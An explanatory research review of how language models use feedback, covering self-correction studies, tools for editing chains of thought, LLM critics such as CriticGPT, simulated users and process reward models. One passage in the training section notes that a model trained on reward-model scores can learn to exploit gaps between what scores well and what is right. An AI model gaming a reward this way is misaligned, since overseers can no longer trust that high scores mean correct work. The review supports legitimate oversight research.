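*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models acted on feedback much better. Each of its 1,000 problems has a checklist of about ten items. When the researchers told models which items they had failed, most large models scored above 90% by the fifth turn. Claude Opus 4.1 went from about 19% to 98.4%. Without this guidance, models barely improved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 1.8 points.

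The difference between RefineBench and Feedback Friction probably comes from how much work the feedback leaves to the model. A failed checklist item states what is missing (like "the discount is $10"), so the model can often just add it, whereas a hint with the answer masked (like "check the discount") still requires the model to do the reasoning. The fact that a model usually acts on explicit requests is therefore weak evidence that it can use a hint on a hard problem.

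### When guessing again works as well

Earlier experiments raised the question of whether models use the content of criticism at all. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) paired GPT-4 with a sound verifier, a program that never misjudges whether a solution is correct. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds to solve each problem. In some runs the verifier reported only that the solution was wrong, and in others it identified the first error or every error. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no feedback or record of earlier attempts, until the verifier accepted an answer.

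The tasks were making 24 from four numbers, colouring a graph so that connected points have different colours, and planning how to stack blocks. A disguised version of the block task replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones.

| Task | One attempt | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
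| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocks | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so a difference of less than about 13 points between two scores near 40% could easily be due to chance. On three of the tasks, more detailed criticism made no clear difference, and fresh attempts did about as well. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier. The exception is the ordinary block task, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% from 25 fresh attempts.

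Fresh attempts work only if something can recognise a correct answer when it appears, so guessing again is rarely an alternative on open questions.

GPT-4 is now an old model, so its results are weak evidence about current large models. A similar result still holds for very small models. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that no form of feedback beat blind resampling when the models could write the same amount of text either way.

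For larger models, the value of criticism depends on what the critic knows. On DKR, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the requirements that a first attempt had failed were met in the best later attempt:

| What the model received | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the fact that they failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a model without the marking criteria | 36.8% |
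| Criticism from a model with the marking criteria | 73.8% |

Feedback from an LLM proxy that knows no more than the model it is judging may therefore be no better than starting again, at least on this kind of task. In programming, however, telling Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate 17 to 26 points above that of independent attempts, presumably because it could work out the cause itself. The same message made a difference of at most 3.3 points for two weaker models.

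Feedback can make a mistake more likely to recur. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. All six became more likely to repeat a failed call once the call and its error message were in the record. They reproduced it exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before. Most of this effect came from the failed call, not the error message, and the models seemed to be copying text from the record.

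This is a reason to delete a faulty line instead of leaving it in place with a comment. But deleting too much can lower performance. When Yen and colleagues replaced a model's earlier attempts with a summary, success fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, a medical test, though it hardly changed in programming.

### Altering a model's own reasoning

A model may also have the opposite problem and accept false feedback. Von Recum and colleagues tested how easily false text can mislead a model. They took nine open models' reasoning on problems in mathematics, science and logic, and cut it off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They then altered it in one of seven ways and had the same model continue from each altered version eight times.

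| Alteration | Median change in the length of the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +6% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −37% |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +18% |
| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +158% |
| Add a wrong step | +16% |
| Insert an invented mathematical fact | +20% |
| Replace the last step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +35% |

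In most cases, the model still reached the correct answer in at least five of its eight continuations on almost every problem. Early alterations did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, with time to reason after each.

The drawback was longer reasoning, as the table shows. The medians are more informative than the averages because one model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much as before even when the added step was correct.

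Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", seem to play a part in recovery. They became more common just after an alteration and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. Paraphrasing the earlier text removed many of them, and the model then continued in the same confident style. The paraphrase kept the meaning but reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, including the false ones. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" improved recovery by 20.5 points after an early piece of unrelated reasoning, but by only about one point after a wrong step.

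These results are reassuring about false insertions, but they don't show how a model would respond to a true correction. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all the models had already solved, so a model that ignored every insertion would have scored perfectly. The same robustness could lead a model to discard a supervisor's correction when its own reasoning is wrong. In one of their examples, a model was given a correct step from another model, wrote "Wait", checked the step and accepted it. But that step agreed with the model's own reasoning, so the model could accept it without changing course.

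### Whether a true correction survives

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested both sides of this question on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the first test, they interrupted a model on a problem it could solve and inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different problem. On the mathematics problems that all 15 models could normally solve every time, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, ranging from 29.3% for LIMO-32B to 98.4% for the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The average is well below the near-complete recovery that von Recum and colleagues found, perhaps because the inserted passages were much longer than a single step.

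In the second test, each model continued from part of a stronger model's correct reasoning on problems it could rarely or never solve alone. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems that were hard for all ten models. Some excerpts already contained the correct answer, but models sometimes rejected it and followed a wrong line of reasoning. Guidance worked better in programming, where the best model solved 47.3%.

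Models sometimes reject correct answers they are given. But a low score on the second test doesn't prove that a model rejected good advice, since the rest of the problem may still have been too hard for it.

Resisting false text and using true text need not conflict. Among the ten models that took both mathematics tests, a model's rank on one was almost unrelated to its rank on the other (a rank correlation of −0.18). When Li and Goyal gave two small models further reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, recovery from false text rose by 15 to 29 points and the use of guidance rose by 8 to 9.

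True corrections also sometimes failed when Wu and colleagues updated tasks partway through. In one programming problem, the original text had a jury award scores from 0 to y, and an update corrected the range to 1 to y. They attribute about 80% of the errors after such updates to self-doubt, in which the model mentions the update, questions whether it is right and continues with its original reasoning. The problem was worse in mathematics than in programming, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss rarely showed it.

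A short note in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user, restored performance on GSM8K and MATH500, but only partly on AIME and programming. However, every update in the experiment was true, so trusting the updates more could only help. The same note might also lead a model to accept a false update.

A model can also recover from an intervention without recognising it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, warned four open models that somebody might have altered their reasoning and asked whether this had happened. The models usually did only slightly better than chance, even when half the reasoning was missing. They could often locate an irrelevant inserted step, but almost never a paraphrased or deleted one. A model that writes "wait" after a planted error may therefore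 be treating the error as its own. This makes acknowledgement the weakest of the three measures for a supervisor.

A fair test of whether a model acts on feedback would include both true and false corrections, on problems the model gets right and problems it gets wrong. Otherwise, a model could score well by accepting or ignoring every correction.

The test would also need a baseline, because models fix some faults without feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a large and a small model improve flawed answers with and without feedback. The large model fixed 89% of naturally occurring faults with feedback and 70% without it, while the small model fixed 53% with feedback and 26% without it. The small model gained more percentage points, but it also had more faults left to fix. As a share of the faults that remained without feedback, the gain was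 about 63% for the large model and 36% for the small one.

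## Studies of people giving feedback, and of language models in their place

In experiments so far, most feedback came from programs or language models. A person who wants to correct a model first has to find the part that needs correcting, and the reasoning may run to thousands of words. Of the 16 weekly chatbot users recruited for *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eleven said they rarely or never reviewed the reasoning.

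### Tools for changing the reasoning

Pang and colleagues built Hippo, a tool that displays a model's reasoning as a tree of topics and subtopics. GPT-4o sorts the chain of thought of another model, DeepSeek-R1, into boxes and marks where R1 has guessed at something only the user knows, such as a travel budget. The tree grows box by box and pauses at each marked guess with a question, which the user can answer or skip. Users can also edit, add or delete any box, and R1 then writes its answer from the edited reasoning. An earlier version paused at every box, but this required too much attention.

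Each participant worked through one everyday dilemma with Hippo and another with the reasoning shown as plain text, which they could also edit. One dilemma was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Participants then rated nine statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about | Plain text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
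| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| A layout that makes the logic clear | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of the model's assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Willingness to use the tool in future | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

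The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two tools were equal. The usual threshold is 0.05, but with nine comparisons, one may well pass by luck. A strict correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.006, and only the first two ratings pass it.

Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo prompted them with a question. With plain text, only four typed in any experience or opinion of their own, and one explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." The questions may therefore have mattered more than the tree, but the study can't separate their effects because the plain text had neither.

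*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) also shows the reasoning as a diagram, which users can change in three ways. They can flag a step, which marks it as faulty but leaves it visible. They can prune a step, which deletes it and everything that depends on it. They can also graft on a step of their own, and the model continues from there. The researchers tested this with 24 people from a local university who had backgrounds in computing and related fields, using the 2023 model Llama-2-70B. The comparison group could read the reasoning but only accept the answer or ask for a completely new solution.

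| Test | Model gives only an answer | Reasoning shown, no editing | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 51.4% | 74.8% | 91.7% |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 63.2% | 79.5% | 94.1% |
| Planning tasks | 45.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% |

In one session, the model had to count the legs on a farm after the farmer had sold some cows and bought some chickens. It correctly reached 98, then added two for the farmer's legs. The participant pruned that step and had the right answer in under 15 seconds. On average, people made 2.1 changes per task and took 285 seconds, compared with 411 seconds in the group that had to start again whenever a solution was wrong.

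The gains are large, but their cause is unclear. Most adults with a university education can solve GSM8K problems without a model, and participants could have done so and then grafted their solutions onto the diagram. Pather and colleagues had no group that worked without the model, so the scores may mostly reflect what the participants already knew. The paper also doesn't say how many problems people solved. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, which would take one person over 100 hours at 285 seconds each, so they probably solved only a sample. Without the sample size, readers can't calculate a margin of error.

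In *Deep Interaction*, the user corrects errors by editing the reasoning text itself. The software compares the edited text with the original, highlights the changed passage and removes most of what follows it, since later steps may depend on the error. It also masks the numbers in the earlier steps so that the model doesn't copy them. A second language model condenses the result into a short prompt, and the first model starts again from the question and that prompt.

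The alternative is to describe the error in the chat. The researchers compared the two methods on Gaokao-MM, a set of Chinese university entrance questions with images, and on STEM20K, their own collection of 20,000 hard science and mathematics questions.

| Test and method | First attempt | After one correction | After four corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM20K, chat | 54.2% | 65.2% | 80.4% |
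| STEM20K, editing | 54.2% | 74.9% | 86.7% |
| Gaokao-MM, chat | 68.0% | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Gaokao-MM, editing | 68.0% | 87.0% | 93.4% |

On STEM20K, one edit corrected 45% of the failed solutions, while one chat message corrected 24%. This fits the earlier finding that a model is more likely to repeat a failed attempt if it is left in the record. But after five rounds, editing was only slightly better than another method in which the user steps in at successive stages (96.8% against 96.1%).

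In these large tests, the edits came from a program called QAgent rather than from people. QAgent used a language model that was given the reference solution. The results therefore concern what happens after an error has been found, provided it was found correctly.

### Feeling in control and finding errors

All three tools might help a person catch more of a model's mistakes, but none of the studies measured this directly. Pang and colleagues write that Hippo lets users "quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations", but the dilemmas they used have no correct answers, and they planted no errors. A participant who deleted a box might have removed a mistake, or just something that didn't interest them. Vis-CoT's accuracy scores come closer to measuring this, since a person usually has to notice an error to fix it. But Pather and colleagues didn't count how many faulty steps people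 missed or how many sound steps they pruned.

Feeling in control can increase people's trust in a system whether or not it helps them detect errors. Vis-CoT's users rated their trust in the system at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.8 in the comparison group. Between 6% and 8% of their final answers were still wrong, and the paper doesn't report whether people trusted those answers any less. People who have rewritten a step have a personal reason to believe the result. With Hippo, seven participants became more cautious about the final answer and seven became less cautious. One of the second seven said they had spent more time on the reasoning and so trusted the answer to reflect their feedback.

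A tool that makes a model easier to steer also makes it easier to steer towards a wrong answer. *Deep Interaction* warns that a model may follow a mistaken correction and then justify it, and Pather and colleagues warn that users might guide a model towards an answer they already believed. Von Recum and colleagues found that models usually recovered from a planted error. This robustness would protect against mistaken guidance, but a tool that highlights the user's edit as important deliberately weakens it.

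Detection would not be hard to test separately. Researchers could plant faults in half of the solutions, give some participants the tool and others plain text, and count misses and false alarms in both groups. They would also need a group that solved the problems without a model.

### What users' comments add

People also correct models without special tools, by replying in the chat. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, from September 2026, collected such replies from 1,000 real conversations. These replies helped both the large model (Gemini-3-Flash) and the small one (Qwen3-8B) fix more faults (see the previous section).

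A third model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, judged whether each revision addressed the comment. This favours revisions by a model that had seen the comment. If a user complained about something that wasn't a fault, a model that did as the user asked would still pass, while one that never saw the complaint would probably fail.

The researchers then asked the judge to compare the two revisions without seeing the comment. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, with ties included in the rest. An LLM proxy that chose between revisions this way would often discard the one that had done what the user wanted.

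The evidence for those two percentages is weak, because they depend on the judge's verdicts about which revisions had fixed the fault. On 63 examples from real conversations, these verdicts agreed with human labels with a kappa of only 0.24. The low kappa may partly reflect lopsided labels, as with Ann and Ben, since most revisions passed. But errors distort these percentages more than the overall repair rates. Suppose the judge wrongly failed one in ten of the roughly 700 revisions in which the large model had fixed the fault without feedback. Then about 70 of the 215 conversations in the set would be there by mistake, with no reason to prefer either version.

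The same study has more reliable results on planted faults, where the judge's verdicts matched human labels much better (kappa 0.81). Gemini-3-Flash damaged good answers in one of four ways. In one example it removed the condition from a database command, so the command deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Among cases where only the revision made with feedback repaired the damage, the judge preferred that revision 80.9% of the time for the small model but only 54.6% for the large one.

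When a damaged copy differed from the original answer only in its faults, the judge preferred the original at least 96.6% of the time. Separate revisions of the same answer differ in many other ways, and those made without feedback contained more changes of style, which the researchers think the judge weighted too heavily. A live judge doesn't compare two versions of a step, so this bias may not affect it, but it can still miss a fault among other details.

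### Shared blind spots

The gap between 80.9% and 54.6% probably comes from how similar the judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was to each model. It easily detected faults that the small Qwen3-8B could not handle, but often had trouble with those that Gemini-3-Flash, a smaller model in its own family, could not handle. When Qwen3-8B judged its own pairs of revisions, its accuracy was 67.6%, about 13 points below Gemini-3.1-Pro's on the same pairs.

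The researchers tested this more directly by having Gemini-3-Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could repair the same fault without help, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. This is a real example of the overlap in errors that the theory section illustrated with made-up numbers. A judge is less reliable on the mistakes that a model like it can't correct alone, which are the mistakes where the model needs a judge.

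In the planted-fault experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Gemini-3-Flash both planted the faults and wrote the "user feedback" about them. When the same model was asked to improve the damaged answers without being told what was wrong, it failed to fix 14% of the faults. The feedback was valuable because it contained information about where the fault was, and a person is only one possible source of that information. The title suggests that people supply something models lack, but this experiment doesn't show that.

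How much information the comment contained also mattered, and more so for the small model:

| Feedback on a planted fault | Large model fixes it | Small model fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

A user who only says "that's wrong" therefore helps a little. Most of the benefit for a weak model comes from the correction itself, which requires the user to know the answer.

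### Two cases where models gave better feedback

People don't always know more than the model. Two studies from 2024 found that language models gave more useful feedback than the people they were compared with. Those models are now old, but the reasons they did better are still informative.

Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, studied feedback on lie detection in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and often lie. GPT-3 read 102 conversations from one game, predicted which messages were lies and gave reasons. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three expert human players each commented on these predictions without knowing which messages were lies. GPT-4 then revised the predictions using one commentator's feedback at a time.

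The score was an F1 for lies, which combines the share of flagged messages that were lies with the share of lies that were flagged. It was about 0.30 with GPT-4's feedback and about 0.23 with the best expert's. Random guessing would score 0.09. The players who had received the messages during the game scored 0.25, so the task is hard for people too.

The experts mostly objected when GPT-3 had wrongly labeled a message a lie, while GPT-4's feedback also pointed out lies that GPT-3 had missed. In one conversation, France told England that Germany had offered to move a fleet to the North Sea. GPT-4's feedback pointed out that Germany had ordered the fleet to Belgium and correctly suggested that France might be lying. The expert discussed only the message that GPT-3 had already flagged.

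This doesn't show that GPT-4 was better at commenting on reasoning as such, because it was a stronger model than GPT-3 and its feedback was partly a second attempt at the task. It was also advising another copy of itself. Still, the content of the feedback mattered. Performance dropped sharply when Banerjee and colleagues shuffled GPT-4's comments so that each went with the wrong conversation, and the words "No feedback." produced no clear improvement over GPT-3's first predictions.

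McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied code review at OpenAI. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write comments on code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code so that the bugs' locations would be known, and checked that an earlier critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code with or without CriticGPT's help, spending about 50 minutes on each review.

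CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the bugs were selected in a way that put models like it at a disadvantage. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors who didn't know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's in 63% of comparisons. But the models also invented far more problems and raised more trivial complaints than people did.

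Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its review and could edit it. Their reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's and more complete than reviews people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than people's. Contractors often deleted the model's comments but seldom added new ones, so the model found most of the problems and the contractors removed some of the false ones. People might have found more themselves if they had read the code before seeing the model's review, but the study didn't test this.

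McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor who read its comments agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. When a second contractor reviewed "flawless" answers without a critic, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic reported a problem. Reading a critic's comments can also lead a reviewer to see a problem that isn't there.

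### Attention, knowledge and cost

McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' reviews to find out why people had done worse. They thought the main reason was that people made fewer comments, followed by missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of the bugs. Fifty minutes is a long time to spend on a short piece of code, so fewer comments doesn't simply mean less effort. A person may feel that the review is done after finding one serious bug, whereas a model will keep listing possible problems for as long as it has been trained to.

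A longer list of comments is more likely to contain the real fault, but also more likely to contain false alarms. CriticGPT's developers could adjust this balance by changing how strongly the system favoured reviews with more comments. They didn't know which setting was best, since that depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In a code review it wastes a few minutes of reading, but if a model halfway through a problem accepts every comment, a false alarm can stop it from reaching the correct answer.

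Length alone doesn't explain why some feedback helps. GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's comments on Diplomacy were five to eight times as long as the experts', but among comments from the same source, longer ones were barely more useful. The students who judged reasoning in Think-with-Me wrote much less than the language model did, but there was no clear difference in the results.

Feedback from models was already much cheaper than feedback from experts in 2023. Each Diplomacy expert earned $100 for about four hours' work, while GPT-4's comments cost $7.59 in total and GPT-3.5's cost 35 cents. The experts' time works out at under two and a half minutes per conversation to read the messages, the state of the board and GPT-3's reasoning and write a comment, so the study compares models with people working quickly. Counting only the cost of producing feedback is also unfair, because somebody may have to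 check a model's comments before anyone can rely on them.

People also contradict each other. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether any two comments on the same conversation conflicted, and it found conflicts among the three experts in all but 48 of 102 cases. The experts agreed least on conversations where GPT-3 had done worst, but one expert's feedback also helped most in those conversations, nearly tripling the score in some of them. A majority vote or an average would have diluted that expert's contribution. People may disagree because they are guessing or because only one of them has understood the problem.

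### Knowing what the user wants

In all these comparisons, an outsider could in principle have found the faults. People have a clearer advantage when the output is judged by what they themselves wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* deliberately left out most such cases. A language model first sorted the users' comments and discarded 52% of them as not applying to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then mention that it should be vegan. This filter was sensible because the researchers wanted feedback for improving models in general, but it means the study provides little evidence about private preferences.

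Hippo has a small example of what the filter removes. One participant, working on the dilemma about a friend who abuses their hospitality, wrote that their own friends "tend to gaslight a little", and the final answer included advice on what to say if the friend did this. Only the user knew this about their friends, just as only the traveller knew that they disliked early flights.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tried to draw out such knowledge before a model starts work. Their users want a website but aren't software experts. The system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks multiple-choice or ranking questions about each. Users can also answer that they don't care or don't know. The system revises the remaining questions as it learns more, then writes a specification of the website. The researchers tested this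 on 37 projects and scored each specification by the share of the user's intended requirements it met.

| Model | No questions | Free conversation | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's main claim is a 54% improvement for Gemini when it used the tree of questions instead of free conversation. But free conversation made Gemini worse than asking nothing, and the tree's improvement over asking nothing is 19%. The 54% also doesn't match the paper's scores for the five parts of the specification, whose plain averages differ by 31%. For Claude, the tree added only about two percentage points over asking nothing. The improvement for GPT-5 is more convincing.

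With this approach, users don't have to search a long text for errors, as they do with the other tools, because the system asks about one decision at a time. It can still miss whatever it doesn't ask about, and Zhou and colleagues warn that an early misunderstanding may grow as later questions build on it.

### When a language model plays the person

DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users in that table, with a full description of the desired website in its prompt. Several other studies of "human" feedback use similar simulated users.

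| Study | Who stood in for the person | What the stand-in knew | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Interaction* | QAgent, a program using a language model | The reference solution | Students, on 200 problems |
| Zhou and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | The complete description of the website | One person, on 10 projects |
| Ye and Benton | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | Grading instructions | None |

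Simulation makes large experiments affordable, and the researchers openly disclose its use. It also removes the difficulties that make human feedback unreliable. QAgent doesn't have to locate the error. The simulated website owner has complete requirements from the start, whereas a real owner may change their mind on seeing the options. Neither simulation is subject to boredom or to the fatigue people feel when they have to approve one step after another.

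A good simulated user also has to lack knowledge that the real user would lack. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude models couldn't play a non-expert, because they never said that they didn't care or didn't know, so the researchers chose DeepSeek-R1, which could. To check it, they gave people the same description and an unfinished conversation and asked them to answer the next question. Two people gave the same answer 72.2% of the time, and R1 matched people 67.7% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested R1 only on questions where the people had agreed, which were presumably the easier ones.

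Their test with a real person has the same limitation. They hired one non-expert for ten projects and gave this person the requirements in advance, so the non-expert was also acting out somebody else's wishes. The specifications improved as the questions went on, but no one in the study used the system to get a website they wanted themselves.

A larger comparison tested QAgent against students on 200 problems that the model had at first got wrong. Within four rounds, QAgent's corrections led to 150 correct solutions and the students' to 172. *Deep Interaction* presents this as evidence that QAgent is a faithful substitute, though the students did better. QAgent's totals after each round were 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers chose the problems to produce them. If so, the success rates are weak evidence about other problems. Similar totals also don't show that QAgent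 and the students made the same corrections. Users of the tool edit lines of the reasoning, but in the procedure printed in the paper, QAgent adds a comment to the question instead.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, replaced the human expert with Claude Opus models, which wrote detailed comments on short stories and on plans for research experiments, and gave each a score. Smaller models then learned from these comments. Ye and Benton call this a simplification compared with using the preferences of actual experts.

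In their design, the simulated expert's score is also the measure of success, so the expert can't be wrong. A real expert might praise a research plan with a hidden flaw, and a model that learned from the praise would learn the mistake too. The experiment can show how efficiently a smaller model learns an expert's judgement, but not whether that judgement is worth learning.

Claude's scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100, but this variation doesn't grow with the number of stories it has read. The method that used the least feedback on stories still needed about 3,000 assessments. One person working at the pace of the Diplomacy experts, whose comments were mostly short, would take about 118 hours to make that many. Only a study with people could show whether the last hundred comments would be as careful as the first.

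## What happens when judgements of reasoning become a training signal

When a judge corrects a model partway through a problem, the correction affects only that solution. Developers can also use the judge's verdicts for training. They can train a process reward model on the verdicts and have it pick the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the model that writes the solutions unchanged. They can also use the reward model's scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains the model to write more of whatever scores well, even in solutions that nobody checks. This is riskier because the model can learn to exploit any gap between what scores well and what is right.

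### From 10,000 labels to 800,000

Uesato and colleagues tried both uses in 2022. They trained reward models to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of solutions to school word problems. The process version learned from human verdicts on whether the steps so far were right. The outcome version had no step labels, so every step counted as correct if the final answer was right. At test time, a language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and they used the reward model's scores to choose which one to submit.

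| How the language model learned | Reward model choosing the solution | Trace error | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Outcome | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Reward from the outcome reward model | Outcome | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then reward from the outcome reward model | Outcome | 3.4% | 12.7% |
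| Imitation, then reward from the process reward model | Process | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Trace error is the share of correct answers with a wrong step in the working. It was clearly highest when the language model learned directly from correct answers, but it differed little between reward models that had learned from people and those that had learned from outcomes.

This is probably because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for such a model than working out the answer and checking the solution against it, though they warn that this may be specific to mathematics. The comparison was also imperfect because, with only 9,856 human labels, they started the process reward model from a trained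 outcome reward model.

Lightman and colleagues collected about 80 times as many step labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains roughly 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get the most from each label, they mainly showed people solutions that the current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, since the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. They collected labels in ten rounds, retraining the model on the new labels between rounds. In experiments with smaller models, each label collected this way was about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones.

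A process reward model trains much like any language model. After each step, it predicts one token, standing for "positive", "negative" or "neutral", and training raises the probability of the label the person chose. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the steps' probabilities. With this method, a long solution can score lower than a short one even when the model is more confident in each of its steps. For example, 30 steps at 98% each score 0.55, while five steps at 90% each score 0.59. Gadetsky and colleagues later found that using only the last step's score worked slightly better for their own model.

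OpenAI's system solved 78.2% of 500 competition problems when its process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so these results only measure how well each method selects a solution.

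The two reward models had also been trained on different solutions, so the results don't isolate the effect of step labels. A fair test required labelling the same solutions in several ways, which would have been too expensive with human labellers. Lightman and colleagues instead used their large process reward model to label the solutions, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data. Outcome labels from the large model also gave better results than simply checking the final answer, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

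The cleanest evidence for process supervision comes from an experiment in which an LLM stood in for human labellers. The LLM's mistakes could not inflate the result, because the test counted correct final answers. But an LLM labels more consistently than a group of people, and probably in a way that is easy for a similar model to learn. The experiment shows that a step label can teach a model more than an outcome label on the same solution, but not that step labels are the best use of a person's time, especially where a program can check the answer.

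Lightman and colleagues think the amount of data explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference in final answers. In Lightman and colleagues' results, a small number of step labels and a large number of outcome labels led to similar performance, but with more step labels, performance was better than with outcome labels.

### What counts as a good step

Few developers can pay for 800,000 labels, so most now generate labels automatically. Human labellers are asked whether a step is right, and each automatic method tests something slightly different. The last column shows these tests applied to the first line of the faulty shirt solution, "25% of 40 is 8, leaving 32", which still reaches the correct answer of $33.

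| Source of the label | A step is good if | The shirt's first line |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The reader finds it correct | Bad |
| Repeated continuations | The model often reaches the right answer from there | Good if the model usually repairs the error |
| Another language model | That model approves it | Depends on what that model misses |
| A reference solution | It matches a calculation in the reference | Bad, as a valid but different method might be |
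| Outcomes alone | Approving it helps to predict a right answer | The correct total favours "good" |
| A model's own probabilities | "Correct" seems a likely continuation | Depends on the model |

The most common automatic method is repeated continuation, also called Monte Carlo estimation, which scores a step by how often the model reaches the correct answer from that point. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can reach a correct answer from an incorrect step. Suppose a weak model never notices the mistake in the shirt's discount, while a strong one corrects it in 18 of 20 continuations. The same incorrect step then scores 0% with the weak model and 90% with the strong one.

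The method may therefore become less informative as models improve. Von Recum and colleagues found that the strongest models they tested recovered from planted errors almost every time, so nearly every faulty step would get a high score with such a model. These scores would still help someone decide whether to let the model continue, but they would be of little use to a teacher who wants to keep false statements out of a lesson.

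Fan and colleagues developed TIPS, a method for learning step judgements from outcomes. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Training reinforces everything the model wrote in the successful attempts, including the step labels, which nobody checks. The idea is that a model will predict better if it examines the steps properly, so training will favour proper examination.

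They compared TIPS with other methods on the same four-billion-parameter model, using ProcessBench's F1 score for finding the first faulty step.

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8 |
| Monte Carlo labels | 61.7 |
| 197,000 outcome labels, AutoPSV method | 45.3 |
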